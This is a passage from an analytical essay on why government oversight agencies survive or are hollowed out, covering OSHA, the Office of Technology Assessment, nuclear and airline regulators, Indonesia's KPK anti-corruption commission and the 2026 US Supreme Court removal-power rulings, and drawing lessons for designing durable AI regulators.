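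Businesses could easily unite against OSHA because it regulated workplaces in every industry, so any employer could have a complaint about it. A firm that disliked a regulator that covered only its industry had few natural allies. The same reasoning applies to AI laws. A law covering five frontier developers gives five companies a strong reason to fight it, while a law covering every business that uses AI could bring hospitals, banks and shops into the opposition.

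A union lawsuit also changed how business argued. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled on the AFL-CIO's challenge to OSHA's asbestos standard. It held that OSHA could consider costs, but that a standard could lawfully put individual firms out of business and was infeasible only if it threatened a whole industry. Firms then emphasised inflation, productivity and jobs across the economy more. The Business Roundtable, for example, published a study that estimated that six regulatory agencies cost 48 of its members an extra $2.6 billion in 1977. Noble argues that the unions never found an equally broad case for workplace safety, so critics could present it as a special interest that everybody else paid for.

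The same business groups helped defeat a proposed Consumer Protection Agency. In a White House memo, *S. 200, The Senate Consumer Protection Act of 1975*, Kendall (1975) explains that the agency would represent consumers before other agencies and the courts. It would have no legal power to make companies change their practices, but the National Association of Manufacturers called it a taxpayer-funded activist group with unprecedented powers to investigate firms. Ralph Nader, the best-known consumer campaigner, at first dismissed the idea because he expected business to capture the agency, but by the 1970s he was leading the campaign for it.

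Cohen traces the bill through Congress. In 1970 the Senate passed it by 74 votes to 4, but the House did not. The House passed it by 344 to 44 in the next Congress and by 293 to 94 in 1974, but opponents in the Senate blocked it by filibuster both times. Both chambers passed versions in 1975, but President Gerald Ford said he would veto the bill, and the House lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Jimmy Carter, who supported the agency, took office in 1977. In February 1978 the House rejected the bill by 227 to 189. Support among House members who voted had fallen from 89 to 45 per cent in about six years.

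The campaign failed even though more than 200 consumer groups, unions and other organisations backed Nader's committee. By 1978 a business coalition formed to fight the bill had more than 400 corporate and trade association members, and business groups spent millions of dollars on advertising and public relations. The Harvard Crimson reports that one part of the consumer campaign, which set up tables at shopping centres across the country, had a budget of $15,000 to $20,000.

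Each side explained the result differently. In *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, Nader blamed campaign contributions. He wrote that House members and their staff had told him they had no difficulty with the bill's merits but could not risk alienating business donors. Nick Rahall, a Democratic congressman, said that taxpayers should not have to fund another bureaucracy to do what existing agencies should already be doing (Office of Congressman Nick Rahall, 1978). Neither man is a neutral witness, since Nader had just lost the campaign and a politician is unlikely to admit that donors influenced his vote.

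Public support was not enough to pass the bill either. Three-quarters of Americans approved of Nader's work in 1975, according to Endeavors' *Lobbying America*, an article about the historian Benjamin Waterhouse's research on business lobbying. Cohen emphasises that business gave voters a competing account of their interests, in which regulation meant higher prices and an interfering government. Congress did not return to the idea of a consumer agency until the financial crisis three decades later, in the narrower form that became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

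Many of the same unions and campaigners supported both the Consumer Protection Agency and OSHA, and many of the same business groups opposed both. Yet supporters of the consumer agency lost in 1978, while OSHA's defenders defeated S. 2153 in 1980. One likely reason is that the consumer groups had to pass a law, whereas OSHA's defenders only had to stop one. A filibuster or a veto can protect an existing agency as easily as it can prevent a new one. Supporters of the frontier AI bills now before Congress, like the consumer groups, have to pass a law, but if they succeed, they will need fewer votes to defend it than they needed to enact it.

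### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on scientific and technical questions from 1972 to 1995. It was an expert body like those that governments have set up to test AI, but it had no power over companies, so it was not an oversight institution in the sense used here. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) finds that Congress created the OTA mainly to get technical advice from outside the executive branch.

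The office had about 190 employees in March 1995 and a budget of $22 million, and it produced around 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Six senators and six representatives oversaw it, with equal numbers from each party, which made it hard for one party to control its work. This arrangement did not protect the office from a Congress that wanted to save money, because it needed a new appropriation every year.

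Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising large spending cuts. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for that budget, said he would end OTA's funding. Congress did so, and the office closed at the end of September 1995.

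Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, points out that Congress never repealed the law that authorised the Office of Technology Assessment. The office therefore still has a legal mandate, though it has had no staff for 31 years.

The usual explanation for the closure is that the office had too few supporters. In February 1995, Congressional Quarterly wrote that the office was an easy target because it had "no large, protective constituency" (quoted by AIP). *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described the office as widely praised but little known to the public.

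There are other possible explanations for OTA's closure. Critics said that it duplicated the work of Congress's other research bodies, but Kunkle shows that members had worried about duplication since before the office existed, and it lasted 23 years anyway. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that its reports took too long, though he also praised some of its long-term studies. Saving money was a real motive, since closing the office provided about 11 per cent of the planned cut, but Congress could have found $22 million elsewhere in a $2.4 billion budget.

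The election best explains the timing. OTA's lack of supporters helps to explain why the new majority chose to close it rather than another support agency, but Blair also gives other reasons. OTA was by far the smallest of these agencies, so Republicans could claim to have closed an entire agency while giving up less than one per cent of the legislative budget. No established congressional procedure depended on its work, so members could do without it. The support agencies were also competing for a shrinking budget, so sparing one meant cutting another more deeply.

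The constituency Blair describes also differs from a mass movement. He writes that OTA had considerable support in both parties but a limited following among ordinary members of Congress. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board and one of its strongest supporters, paid tribute to its staff in *In Memoriam* (1995). If several hundred members had relied on its reports every week, the office might have survived without any campaign by voters.

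A fair test would need a second small research agency that faced the same cut with many more supporters, and there was none. The evidence supports the claim that having few backers made OTA politically easy to close once a new majority wanted something to close, which is weaker than the usual claim.

Attempts to revive the office have also attracted limited support. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reports that 34 House Democrats backed a request for six million dollars for it in May 2025. The statute is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office without passing a new one. It has stayed closed mostly because too few legislators have been persuaded to fund it.

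### Consumer advocates against an airline regulator

The Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board had the strongest formal insulation among the agencies in these cases that Congress later abolished. Both had commissioners from more than one party who served fixed terms, and a president could dismiss them only for cause.

Congress created the Commission in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained about railway charges, and later gave it authority over trucking. The Board grew out of a 1938 law that the airlines' trade association supported. It set air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes, which protected existing airlines from new competitors.

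By the 1970s many economists and consumer advocates, including Nader, argued that the Board kept fares too high. Most large airlines and their unions wanted to keep the system. The critics found allies in both parties and inside the Board, whose chairman, Alfred Kahn, favoured deregulation. A 1978 law gradually removed the Board's powers over fares and routes, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a smaller body.

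Advocates can therefore help to end an agency as well as defend one. In Lewis's terms, they raised L, the loss that legislators suffered from the agency's policy, by showing voters what the Board cost them. Fixed terms and party balance did not protect the Board because its critics objected to its purpose, and replacing its members would not have satisfied them. The Board's insulation from presidents also did not stop it from serving the industry it regulated.

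The advocates did not oppose regulation in general, and in the same years Nader was campaigning for a new consumer agency. Congress left airline safety rules in place under a separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration. Noble reviewed opinion polls and found the same distinction among the public, which doubted the benefits of economic regulation of airlines and trucking but strongly supported rules on product safety, pollution and workplace hazards.

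An AI regulator could end up with or without organised backers. If it licensed frontier developers and the licences mainly kept out smaller competitors, consumer groups that had supported it might decide that it protected the industry. Its designers could reduce this risk by separating safety decisions from decisions about who may enter the market.

### Nuclear regulation before and after 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, a combination that could leave workers poorly protected. Government agencies had been studying uranium miners' exposure to radiation since the 1940s, and by 1960 they had strong evidence that radon gas was causing lung cancer among them. Yet as late as 1966, protection in the mines was absent or inadequate.

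Four agencies shared responsibility for the mines. Noble describes how the Interior and Labor departments deferred to the Commission on national security grounds and the Commission deferred to its contractors, so the companies were in effect regulating themselves.

Unions did little to change this at first. The AFL-CIO protested half-heartedly and backed off when the Labor Department resisted. Officials of the oil and chemical workers' union accepted the Commission's position that low-level radiation had no cumulative effects. Utah miners went to court and won national press attention, and a few Washington activists kept up the pressure. In 1967 Esther Peterson, an assistant labour secretary, made a well-publicised visit to a uranium mine. Her department then issued exposure standards despite the Commission's opposition, but the department still accepted the exposure levels the Commission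 recommended.

The Commission lost part of its control over safety in that dispute but remained intact. In the early 1970s, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups challenged it more directly, using public hearings to question whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Some of the Commission's own staff shared their doubts. In 1974 Congress split the Commission, giving its research and development work to one new agency and its regulatory work to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

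The critics had helped to discredit the idea that one body could both promote and police an industry. But the oil crisis had also given politicians a reason to create an agency for energy research, so the split might have happened without the critics. Their clearest contribution was to make the separation of regulation from promotion a political issue. An AI agency would face the same conflict if it were told both to speed up the industry and to restrain it.

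The new regulator received strong formal protection. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and under its statute a president can dismiss them only for cause. Its position among organised groups is less secure. According to Noble, building unions supported nuclear power and clashed with environmental groups over it. An organisation that cared about the industry could therefore want the regulator to be either more lenient or much stricter.

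The legal protection has not stopped presidents from intervening. In May 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Commission to rewrite its rules and decide licence applications faster. The following month he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause. The statute still describes the agency as independent, but in 2026 that independence depends partly on the Supreme Court's ruling about removal protection.

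### Comparing the cases

| Case | Organised beforehand | Insulation | Main threat | Terminated? | Hollowed out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drugs | Women's clubs and consumer groups | Weak | Loss of capacity over time | No | Weakened by 2009 |
| Workplace and mine safety | Unions, though most leaders came late | Weak, except for mandatory mine inspections | Business campaigns, then staff and budget cuts | No | Partly, with a sharp fall in OSHA enforcement in 2025 |
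| Office of Technology Assessment | Few groups outside Congress | Balanced board, but dependent on yearly funding | A new majority looking for cuts | Yes, 1995 | Completely, although the statute remains |
| Airline Board and Commerce Commission | Airlines; farmers and merchants | Strong | Economists and consumer advocates | Yes, 1984 and 1995 | Congress removed most powers before closure |
| Consumer Protection Agency | More than 200 groups | Planned as independent | More than 400 firms and trade associations | Never created | Does not apply |
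| Nuclear regulation | Scientists and environmental groups, before 1974 | Strong | Presidential control | Original Commission split in 1974; successor survives | Independence reduced since 2025; effect on capacity unclear |

Taken at face value, the table suggests that organised groups explain legal survival better than insulation does. The FDA and OSHA, which had organised supporters before they were created but little formal protection, still exist, while the Airline Board and the Commerce Commission no longer exist despite their strong formal protection.

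The agencies' purposes could explain the same pattern. The survivors all protect people from injury or illness, while the two abolished commissions mainly regulated prices and competition. In a 1981 poll that Noble cites, taken at the height of Ronald Reagan's campaign for deregulation, two-thirds of Americans opposed sharp cuts in OSHA's enforcement. Most of them probably did not belong to any organisation defending the agency. Politicians may have been responding to this wider opinion, in which case the unions received credit for a result they only partly produced.

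None of the six agencies is a health or safety regulator that the public liked but no group had organised to defend, so the cases cannot separate the two explanations. They also include no agency that clearly lacked both supporters and insulation. OTA comes closest, because its balanced board did not protect its budget. Without more agencies like it, there is no baseline for judging how much protection supporters or insulation added.

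The evidence suggests that organised groups are less able to protect an agency from hollowing out than from repeal. OSHA had unions, local safety groups and public opinion on its side, but it still lost most of its ability to visit workplaces regularly. A repeal bill gives defenders a date, a vote and a list of legislators to persuade, while a budget that fails to keep up with the number of workplaces does not. Groups that can defeat repeal may therefore fail to prevent underfunding for decades.

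## Anti-corruption agencies that met powerful opponents

Anti-corruption agencies investigate the ministers, legislators and police chiefs who write their laws, approve their budgets and choose their leaders. Legislators may oppose such an agency because they fear prison, a more serious threat than the loss of a donor that might turn them against a workplace inspectorate. In Lewis's terms, the loss L that the agency causes politicians is large and personal. If organised groups or legal insulation can save an agency from opponents like these, they should also help a regulator whose opponents in government have less at stake.

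Governments set up dozens of these agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s, often under foreign pressure, and advocates hoped that formal separation from the government would keep them effective. Tomic's *Breaking Through Political Barriers* concludes that formal separation has not been enough. A government without formal control of an agency can still informally influence appointments, intimidate officials, or exert influence through the police and courts that the agency needs to finish its cases. Drawing on research into agencies' reputations, Tomic argues that an agency with less formal separation can be safer if it has built supportive audiences.

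### Eight agencies that lasted a decade

*From Underdogs to Watchdogs* (Kuris, 2014) used interviews and archives to compare anti-corruption agencies in eight young democracies. All eight had operated for at least ten years and still existed when the study ended. The comparison can therefore show how surviving agencies fought back, but not whether agencies that closed had tried the same methods.

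Each agency risked being destroyed by powerful people if it pursued them, and losing the public support it needed if it left them alone. Four agencies chose prominent cases, and four mostly kept to quieter work such as prevention and education.

| Country | Approach | Law enforcement powers | Support or lack of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Prominent cases | Yes | Talks on joining the European Union gave it political cover |
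| Indonesia | Prominent cases | Yes | Protesters, courts and foreign diplomats backed it |
| Latvia | Prominent cases | Yes | Citizens and independent media backed it against parliament |
| Slovenia | Prominent cases | No | Mass protests followed its findings |
| Botswana | Quieter work | Yes | Critics said it avoided senior figures |
| Ghana | Quieter work | No | Its director helped to found civic groups |
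| Lithuania | Quieter work after 2004 | Yes | Few allies at home, but American aid |
| Mauritius | Quieter work | Yes | Journalists and civic groups complained of neglect |

The agencies with strong allies had usually worked to win them. Indonesia's agency gave reporters press rooms with computers and regular updates, and it shared information with civic groups during investigations. It also used its surveillance equipment to find suspects the attorney general's office wanted, which gave another part of the state a reason to value it. In Latvia, the public and the press defended the agency when the legislature interfered with its investigations. The president dissolved parliament, and the next election brought a reformist coalition to power.

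Lithuania's agency had no such allies when it investigated ministers and legislators before the 2004 elections. Politicians forced out its director, Valentinas Junokas, and threatened to close the agency. Junokas said they dropped the threat because they did not want to endanger a multimillion-dollar American assistance programme. If he is right, a foreign government's aid saved the agency from closure. Even so, the next director shifted its emphasis from investigations to prevention.

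Ghana's anti-corruption agency existed before the country had any civil society groups focused on corruption. Its director, Emile Short, encouraged people to form such groups and personally organised a local chapter of Transparency International, a global anti-corruption group, hoping that the agency and the groups would work as a coalition. The agency was building its own support, as OSHA did with its grants to local safety groups. The case for pre-deployment groups relies on the opposite order, with the groups coming first. An AI regulator could, like Ghana's agency, help to build the groups that later defend it.

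Agencies kept outside support more easily when they were well managed. Latvia's agency hired about 130 people in roughly a year, without formal hiring procedures. It later discovered that two employees had stolen seized assets worth about $300,000, and its credibility collapsed. Indonesia's agency spent nearly a year recruiting staff and writing procedures before it announced its first case. The public grew impatient, but the delay did little lasting harm.

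### Whether strong powers help

The table suggests that having "teeth" does not determine how boldly an anti-corruption agency acts. Campaigners often use the word when calling for agencies with powers to search, arrest and sometimes prosecute. Slovenia's commission had none of these powers, yet its reports on corruption among the country's leaders contributed to mass protests and a change of government. Botswana's agency could make arrests but concentrated on prevention.

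Strong powers also give an agency's opponents more reason to attack it. Kuris found that enforcement against named individuals provoked the fiercest retaliation, even when the penalty was only a fine. Reports about whole offices or systems rarely did. An agency with fewer powers also costs less to run and is less useful to a government that wants to harass its rivals.

The disadvantage is that such an agency depends on others to act. Slovenia's commission could demand documents and publish what it found, but police and prosecutors had to bring any criminal case. An AI institute that tests models and publishes the results would be in a similar position. Developers would have less reason to attack it than to attack a regulator that could block a release, but its survival would achieve little if nobody acted on its findings.

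### Indonesia's commission and the defence of 2009

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) was created partly in response to public demand. Ending "corruption, collusion and nepotism" was a central demand of the *reformasi* movement that brought down President Suharto in 1998. Parliament passed the law creating the KPK in 2002, under pressure from reformers at home and from international institutions that wanted freer markets. The law allowed the KPK to tap telephones and prosecute its own cases. By 2019 it had lost only one of more than 500 prosecutions, according to *Amendments spell disaster for the KPK*, an analysis published by the University of Melbourne's Indonesia at Melbourne.

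In 2009, after the KPK had begun investigating senior police officers, the police arrested two of its commissioners, Chandra Hamzah and Bibit Rianto, on extortion charges. A police chief compared the KPK to a gecko fighting a crocodile. The Hindu reports that students took up the gecko as their symbol and demonstrated in support of the KPK. A Facebook page started by a private citizen quickly attracted 1.2 million supporters. The president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, set up an independent inquiry, which cleared both men. The police dropped the charges and admitted fabricating evidence, and parliament abandoned an attempt to reduce the KPK's powers.

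The KPK's rules had made the two men easier to defend. Commissioners had to keep a log of all their social meetings, and Kuris reports that these records showed the charges were groundless. The head of the KPK, Antasari Azhar, had not recorded his outside meetings. When police arrested him for murder, few people campaigned for his release, although the legal scholar Simon Butt later concluded that prosecutors had produced no credible evidence of his guilt.

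Protesters may not deserve most of the credit for saving the KPK. Melbourne Asia Review's *Indonesia demonstrates that civil society as a backbone of democracy is a myth* argues that divisions within the governing coalition saved it. Three parties in Yudhoyono's coalition supported the protests to improve their own bargaining position. But they could gain from doing so only because the cause was popular. Most plausibly, the protests made attacking the KPK politically riskier, and the parties used that risk to put pressure on the government from within.

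### The 2019 law

Legislators kept trying to weaken the KPK. Indonesia at Melbourne's *Corruption eradication in 2016* describes two failed attempts to revise the law governing the agency in 2015, a year when civil society's support was "comparatively tepid". The KPK could therefore survive an attack without a large public campaign, but the weaker support also suggested that later attacks might succeed.

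On 17 September 2019, a few months after President Joko Widodo won a second term, parliament amended the KPK law. It had debated the bill behind closed doors, without hearing from the KPK. Only 107 legislators were present for the vote, short of the 281 needed for a quorum. A deputy speaker claimed that 289 had voted, some through messaging apps. Many legislators had a personal interest in the result. The watchdog Indonesia Corruption Watch counted about two dozen members of that parliament whom the KPK had pursued or was pursuing.

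The amendment left the KPK in existence but changed its position in several ways:

- It placed the KPK in the executive branch, a change that the Constitutional Court later upheld.
- It created a supervisory board, whose members the president chose. As enacted, the law required the board's written approval for wiretaps, searches and seizures.
- It let the KPK drop a case that it had not finished within two years. The old law had banned it from dropping cases against named suspects, so that nobody could bribe it to do so.
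- It made employees civil servants. By June 2021, 75 of them had failed the required test and faced dismissal, according to The Jakarta Post's *Destroying the KPK consolidating oligarchic power* (2021).

An earlier, harsher draft would have given parliament the final say over the board's members and required every investigator to come from the police. Protests may have helped to remove these provisions, but the evidence is unclear. Widodo announced that he had rejected parts of the bill, but several of the measures he named were not in it.

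### Why the defence failed

This time no party in the governing coalition sided with the protesters. Activists were also divided. Many had supported Widodo as a reformer, and some now worked for his government. Indonesia at Melbourne's *The end of the KPK at the hands of the good president* describes how Widodo's supporters spread a dubious claim that Islamists had infiltrated the KPK. Some activists also argued that its wiretaps violated privacy and that nobody supervised it. *The limits of civil society activism in Indonesia* (Mudhoffir, 2022) finds that many activists justified the attempts to paralyse the agency. The protests spread across the country but had no clear leadership, and their demands sometimes conflicted.

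The two attacks also differed in kind. In 2009 the public could see two people under arrest, and the KPK had records to prove them innocent. The government could present the 2019 amendment as better oversight of a powerful agency, a reasonable aim in itself. Opponents had little time to explain why this particular supervisory board would be harmful.

The KPK's leadership was another weak point, because an agency finds it harder to rally supporters if its opponents have chosen its head. The government appointed the committee that shortlisted new commissioners, and parliament chose from the list. In 2019 parliament picked a police general, Firli Bahuri, as chairman, although he had been accused of serious ethics violations in an earlier job at the KPK.

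The electoral calendar is a limited explanation for the amendment. Widodo had just won his final term and would not face voters again, but Yudhoyono was in the same position when police arrested the commissioners in 2009. East Asia Forum's *The weakening of Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission* (2020) attributes the amendment to a trigger acting on forces that had been building for years, and rejects the idea that an unexpected realignment after the 2019 election was responsible. This account fits the repeated attempts before 2019.

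Several things changed between 2009 and 2019, so one agency's history is not enough to establish which mattered most. The split in the coalition is the strongest candidate. There were large protests in both years, but only the 2009 protesters had allies in the government powerful enough to stop the attack.

### A less independent agency that still makes arrests

The KPK still arrests officials. *KPK arrests in regions raise alarm over systemic corruption* (Pinandhita, 2026) reports that the agency had arrested ten regional heads by mid-July 2026. In June it arrested a serving deputy minister, Silmy Karim, for alleged corruption under the previous president. In October it detained five people over the use of emergency relief funds, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia's disaster chief's brother among five arrested over alleged graft*.

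The KPK's independence has suffered more. An assessment by Transparency International's Indonesian chapter put the public's rating of the agency's independence at 83 per cent in 2019 and found that it had since fallen sharply (Saptohutomo, 2023, *KPK's independence, integrity and performance plummet after 2019 KPK Law revisions*). ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, described the KPK in 2024 as short of staff and money. It also noted an extortion case involving the agency's chief and a growing belief that politicians used the KPK against their rivals.

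This kind of damage may not show up in the usual signs of hollowing out. An agency may arrest as many people as before while sparing anyone the president wants to protect. Researchers counting arrests would need to record whose allies the suspects were, and even then outsiders would not know which cases the KPK had declined to open. An AI regulator could similarly carry out a steady number of inspections without ever inspecting the government's favourite developer.

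Okezone News' *Ferry Amsari Sebut Revisi UU KPK Picu Turunnya Indeks Persepsi Korupsi* (2026) reports that the constitutional law scholar Feri Amsari blames the 2019 amendment for the fall in Indonesia's Corruption Perceptions Index score from 40 to 37. The timing fits, but many other things affect how corrupt a country seems, so the fall is weak evidence of the amendment's effect.

Restoring the old law has proved difficult, since the KPK's defenders now have to get a bill passed rather than just block one. Abraham Samad, a former head of the KPK, said he asked President Prabowo Subianto in January 2026 to restore it, according to JPNN's *Ketua KPK Setyo Budiyanto Tak Mau Terjebak* (2026). Widodo now supports revising the law again, which Indonesia Corruption Watch called an attempt to wash his hands of a past mistake. But in February Prabowo's state secretary said the government had no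 plan to discuss restoring the old law.

The Indonesian government is also considering a bill that would narrow the definition of financial losses that count as corruption, to reassure officials and investors. The Jakarta Post's *Graft reform at a crossroads* (2026) accepts that the present law can punish honest business decisions, but warns that a loose revision would let corrupt officials escape. Such a change could reduce what the KPK can prosecute, even if the agency itself stays the same.

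### Evidence from many countries

Villanueva (2022), in *Conditional and Differential*, used three linked studies to test civil society's role in reducing corruption. The first, a statistical analysis of many countries, found that civil society could not do so alone. The conditions in which groups operated, clear laws, predictable enforcement and an impartial civil service also mattered.

The other two studies used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome. One covered 33 episodes between 1994 and 2017 in which democracies became more authoritarian. Perceived corruption was high where strong civil society organisations, extensive media freedom and wide, independent public debate were all absent. Either severe political exclusion or a lack of social and political integration was also enough on its own to produce high perceived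 corruption.

The third study covered 30 democracies that had not gone through such a decline. In these countries, low perceived corruption was associated with open public debate and the absence of severe political exclusion. Strong civil society organisations made no consistent difference, alone or in combination with other conditions. This may be because organised groups matter most where other protections are failing, and add little to what the press and courts already do in a stable democracy.

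These results bear only indirectly on durable oversight, because Villanueva measured corruption, not whether agencies survived. Perceptions of corruption can also mislead. Slovenia was seen as relatively free of corruption until its commission published evidence to the contrary, so a successful watchdog can make a country look more corrupt. Still, the importance of media freedom and public debate fits Kuris's finding that the four more confrontational agencies benefited from fairly independent media, impartial courts and reformist politicians.

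### What carries over to AI regulators

An AI regulator mainly threatens companies, so fewer legislators have a personal reason to destroy it. The same amount of public support might therefore protect an AI regulator better than it protected the KPK, Indonesia's anti-corruption agency. This advantage would shrink if the regulator inspected the government's own AI systems, or if ministers' economic plans depended on a developer the regulator was trying to restrain.

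Public support may also be harder to win. Most people understand bribery, and protesters in Indonesia, Latvia and Slovenia defended their agencies in patriotic terms. Few people would recognise a flawed safety test, and when an AI regulator prevents an accident, the public sees nothing comparable to an official's arrest. Foreign pressure is less likely to help, too. The United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based, does not depend on foreign aid or need to meet the European Union's membership conditions.

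An AI regulator could copy the record-keeping of Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, the KPK, whose commissioners had to log their social meetings. A log of every meeting with developers would give the regulator evidence if an opponent accused its staff of favouritism.

Supporters of an AI regulator should also expect an attack that looks like a reform. A bill might create a board to approve the regulator's inspections, and some civil liberties groups could sincerely welcome the board as a check on government power. The Indonesian law suggests what to look for in such a bill. It let the president choose its board's members, and it set no criteria for judging wiretap requests and no binding deadline for answering them.

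## The test of legal insulation in the United States, 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump overrode the legal protection of agency heads without changing any statute, whereas Indonesia's parliament had to pass a law to weaken its anti-corruption commission. In his second term, Trump has dismissed dozens of officials whom Congress had said a president could remove only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). He argued that such limits were unconstitutional, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court largely agreed.

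### Humphrey's Executor and the dismissals of 2025

The limits rested on a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and its statute let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court recounted the case in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). William Humphrey, a commissioner, disliked much of the agency's work and called it "an instrument of oppression". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

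Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that a president may dismiss executive officers, in that case a postmaster in Oregon. It unanimously made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that the FTC of the time mainly helped Congress and the courts, so its commissioners did not use the president's executive power and did not have to answer to him. Congress relied on this exception when it created many later agencies.

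Humphrey's Executor is an odd basis for the idea that insulation protects strong oversight, because Humphrey himself wanted the FTC to do less. Insulation keeps officials in place whatever they think of their agency's mission. The ruling also came too late to return Humphrey to his job, so his estate could win only money.

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

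Slaughter sued, and a federal judge ordered her reinstatement. An appeals court let the order stand, but the Supreme Court suspended it in September 2025 while it considered the case. The Court had already suspended orders reinstating members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board. In practice, these officials lost their protection from removal months before the Court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

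### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts based his opinion on the Constitution, which gives executive power to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do that alone, so other officers use his power on his behalf. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them because he is responsible for what they do. In support, he cited the 1789 debates in the first Congress, where James Madison argued that legislators had no right to limit the president's power to dismiss officers.

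Roberts then turned to the modern FTC, which enforces some 80 statutes. It writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. The Court treated all three activities as executive and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. A commission that could write binding safety rules for AI developers, fine them or sue them would have the same kinds of power, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal.

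Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that its drafters did not debate it at their convention. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of her opinion, she argued that the founders and later judges held a wider range of views than the majority admitted. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to work out which other officials had lost their protection.

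The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect judges on specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, or lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency's head. It also did not explicitly exempt ordinary civil servants from its ruling. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy, with an exception*, thought this omission might give the president more authority over them, although other precedents still protect them. If the Court also overturned those precedents, a president could hollow out an agency much more easily, by dismissing its inspectors as well as its commissioners.

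The opinion leaves some room for bodies that only gather information. Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature". An institute that tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore keep a head protected from removal. It is unclear whether the institute could also force developers to hand over their models. Protection from the president would not guarantee its survival, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed.

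### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the central bank, while she challenges her dismissal (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board.

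Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. They held that a president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond, perhaps only in writing, before dismissing her, and that courts can review his reasons. They did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissing Cook, so Trump can try again after following that procedure.

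The majority upheld the Federal Reserve's protection by citing its predecessors, the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated at a distance from presidents in the country's early decades. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Sotomayor had asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The two rulings suggest that other agencies might win an exemption by finding a similar precedent from the founding era, which an AI regulator would struggle to do.

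*Cook* also shows how much it matters who holds the office during the lawsuit. Cook has kept voting at the Federal Reserve. Slaughter was out of office for most of her case, and even a final victory could not have given her back the votes she missed.

### Accountability to voters

The majority's argument is partly about democracy. If an independent commission does its job badly, the president can say he had no power over it, and voters cannot dismiss its members. Roberts wrote that when a president controls the agency, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, makes the same case for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group. She writes that under the old system, officials set policy and brought cases affecting millions of people with no meaningful check on their power.

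The majority also denied that insulated agencies are above politics. It argued that an agency outside the president's control tends to follow Congress instead, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. The majority took this to mean that Congress had taken power that belonged to the president. In Lewis's theory, the same tendency is a strength because it makes an agency less likely to be abolished.

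The argument for independent agencies is that some decisions should depend on evidence. In an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter said that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts". A president who can dismiss an AI commissioner overnight can also end the commissioner's investigation of a developer whose help he needs.

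Accountability works best when a president openly changes an agency's policy and voters can judge the results. It works less well when an agency quietly drops an investigation, because few voters will hear about it. A presidential election also decides hundreds of questions at once, so a vote for a candidate is weak evidence that people wanted a particular law to go unenforced.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but raised another difficulty. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and settle disputes on the understanding that presidents would not control them. The Court's usual practice is to strike out the removal clause and leave the rest of the statute in force, so the president now controls those powers. Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a bill to take them back. The bargain that McCubbins and his colleagues described in 1989 has therefore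 failed as its designers feared, and one side has lost its safeguard while the other keeps the agency.

### One precedent, many agencies

The for-cause clauses in dozens of statutes all depended on the same precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that roughly two dozen agencies besides the FTC are affected, while ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* counted more than 50 agencies and corporations when the Court took the case.

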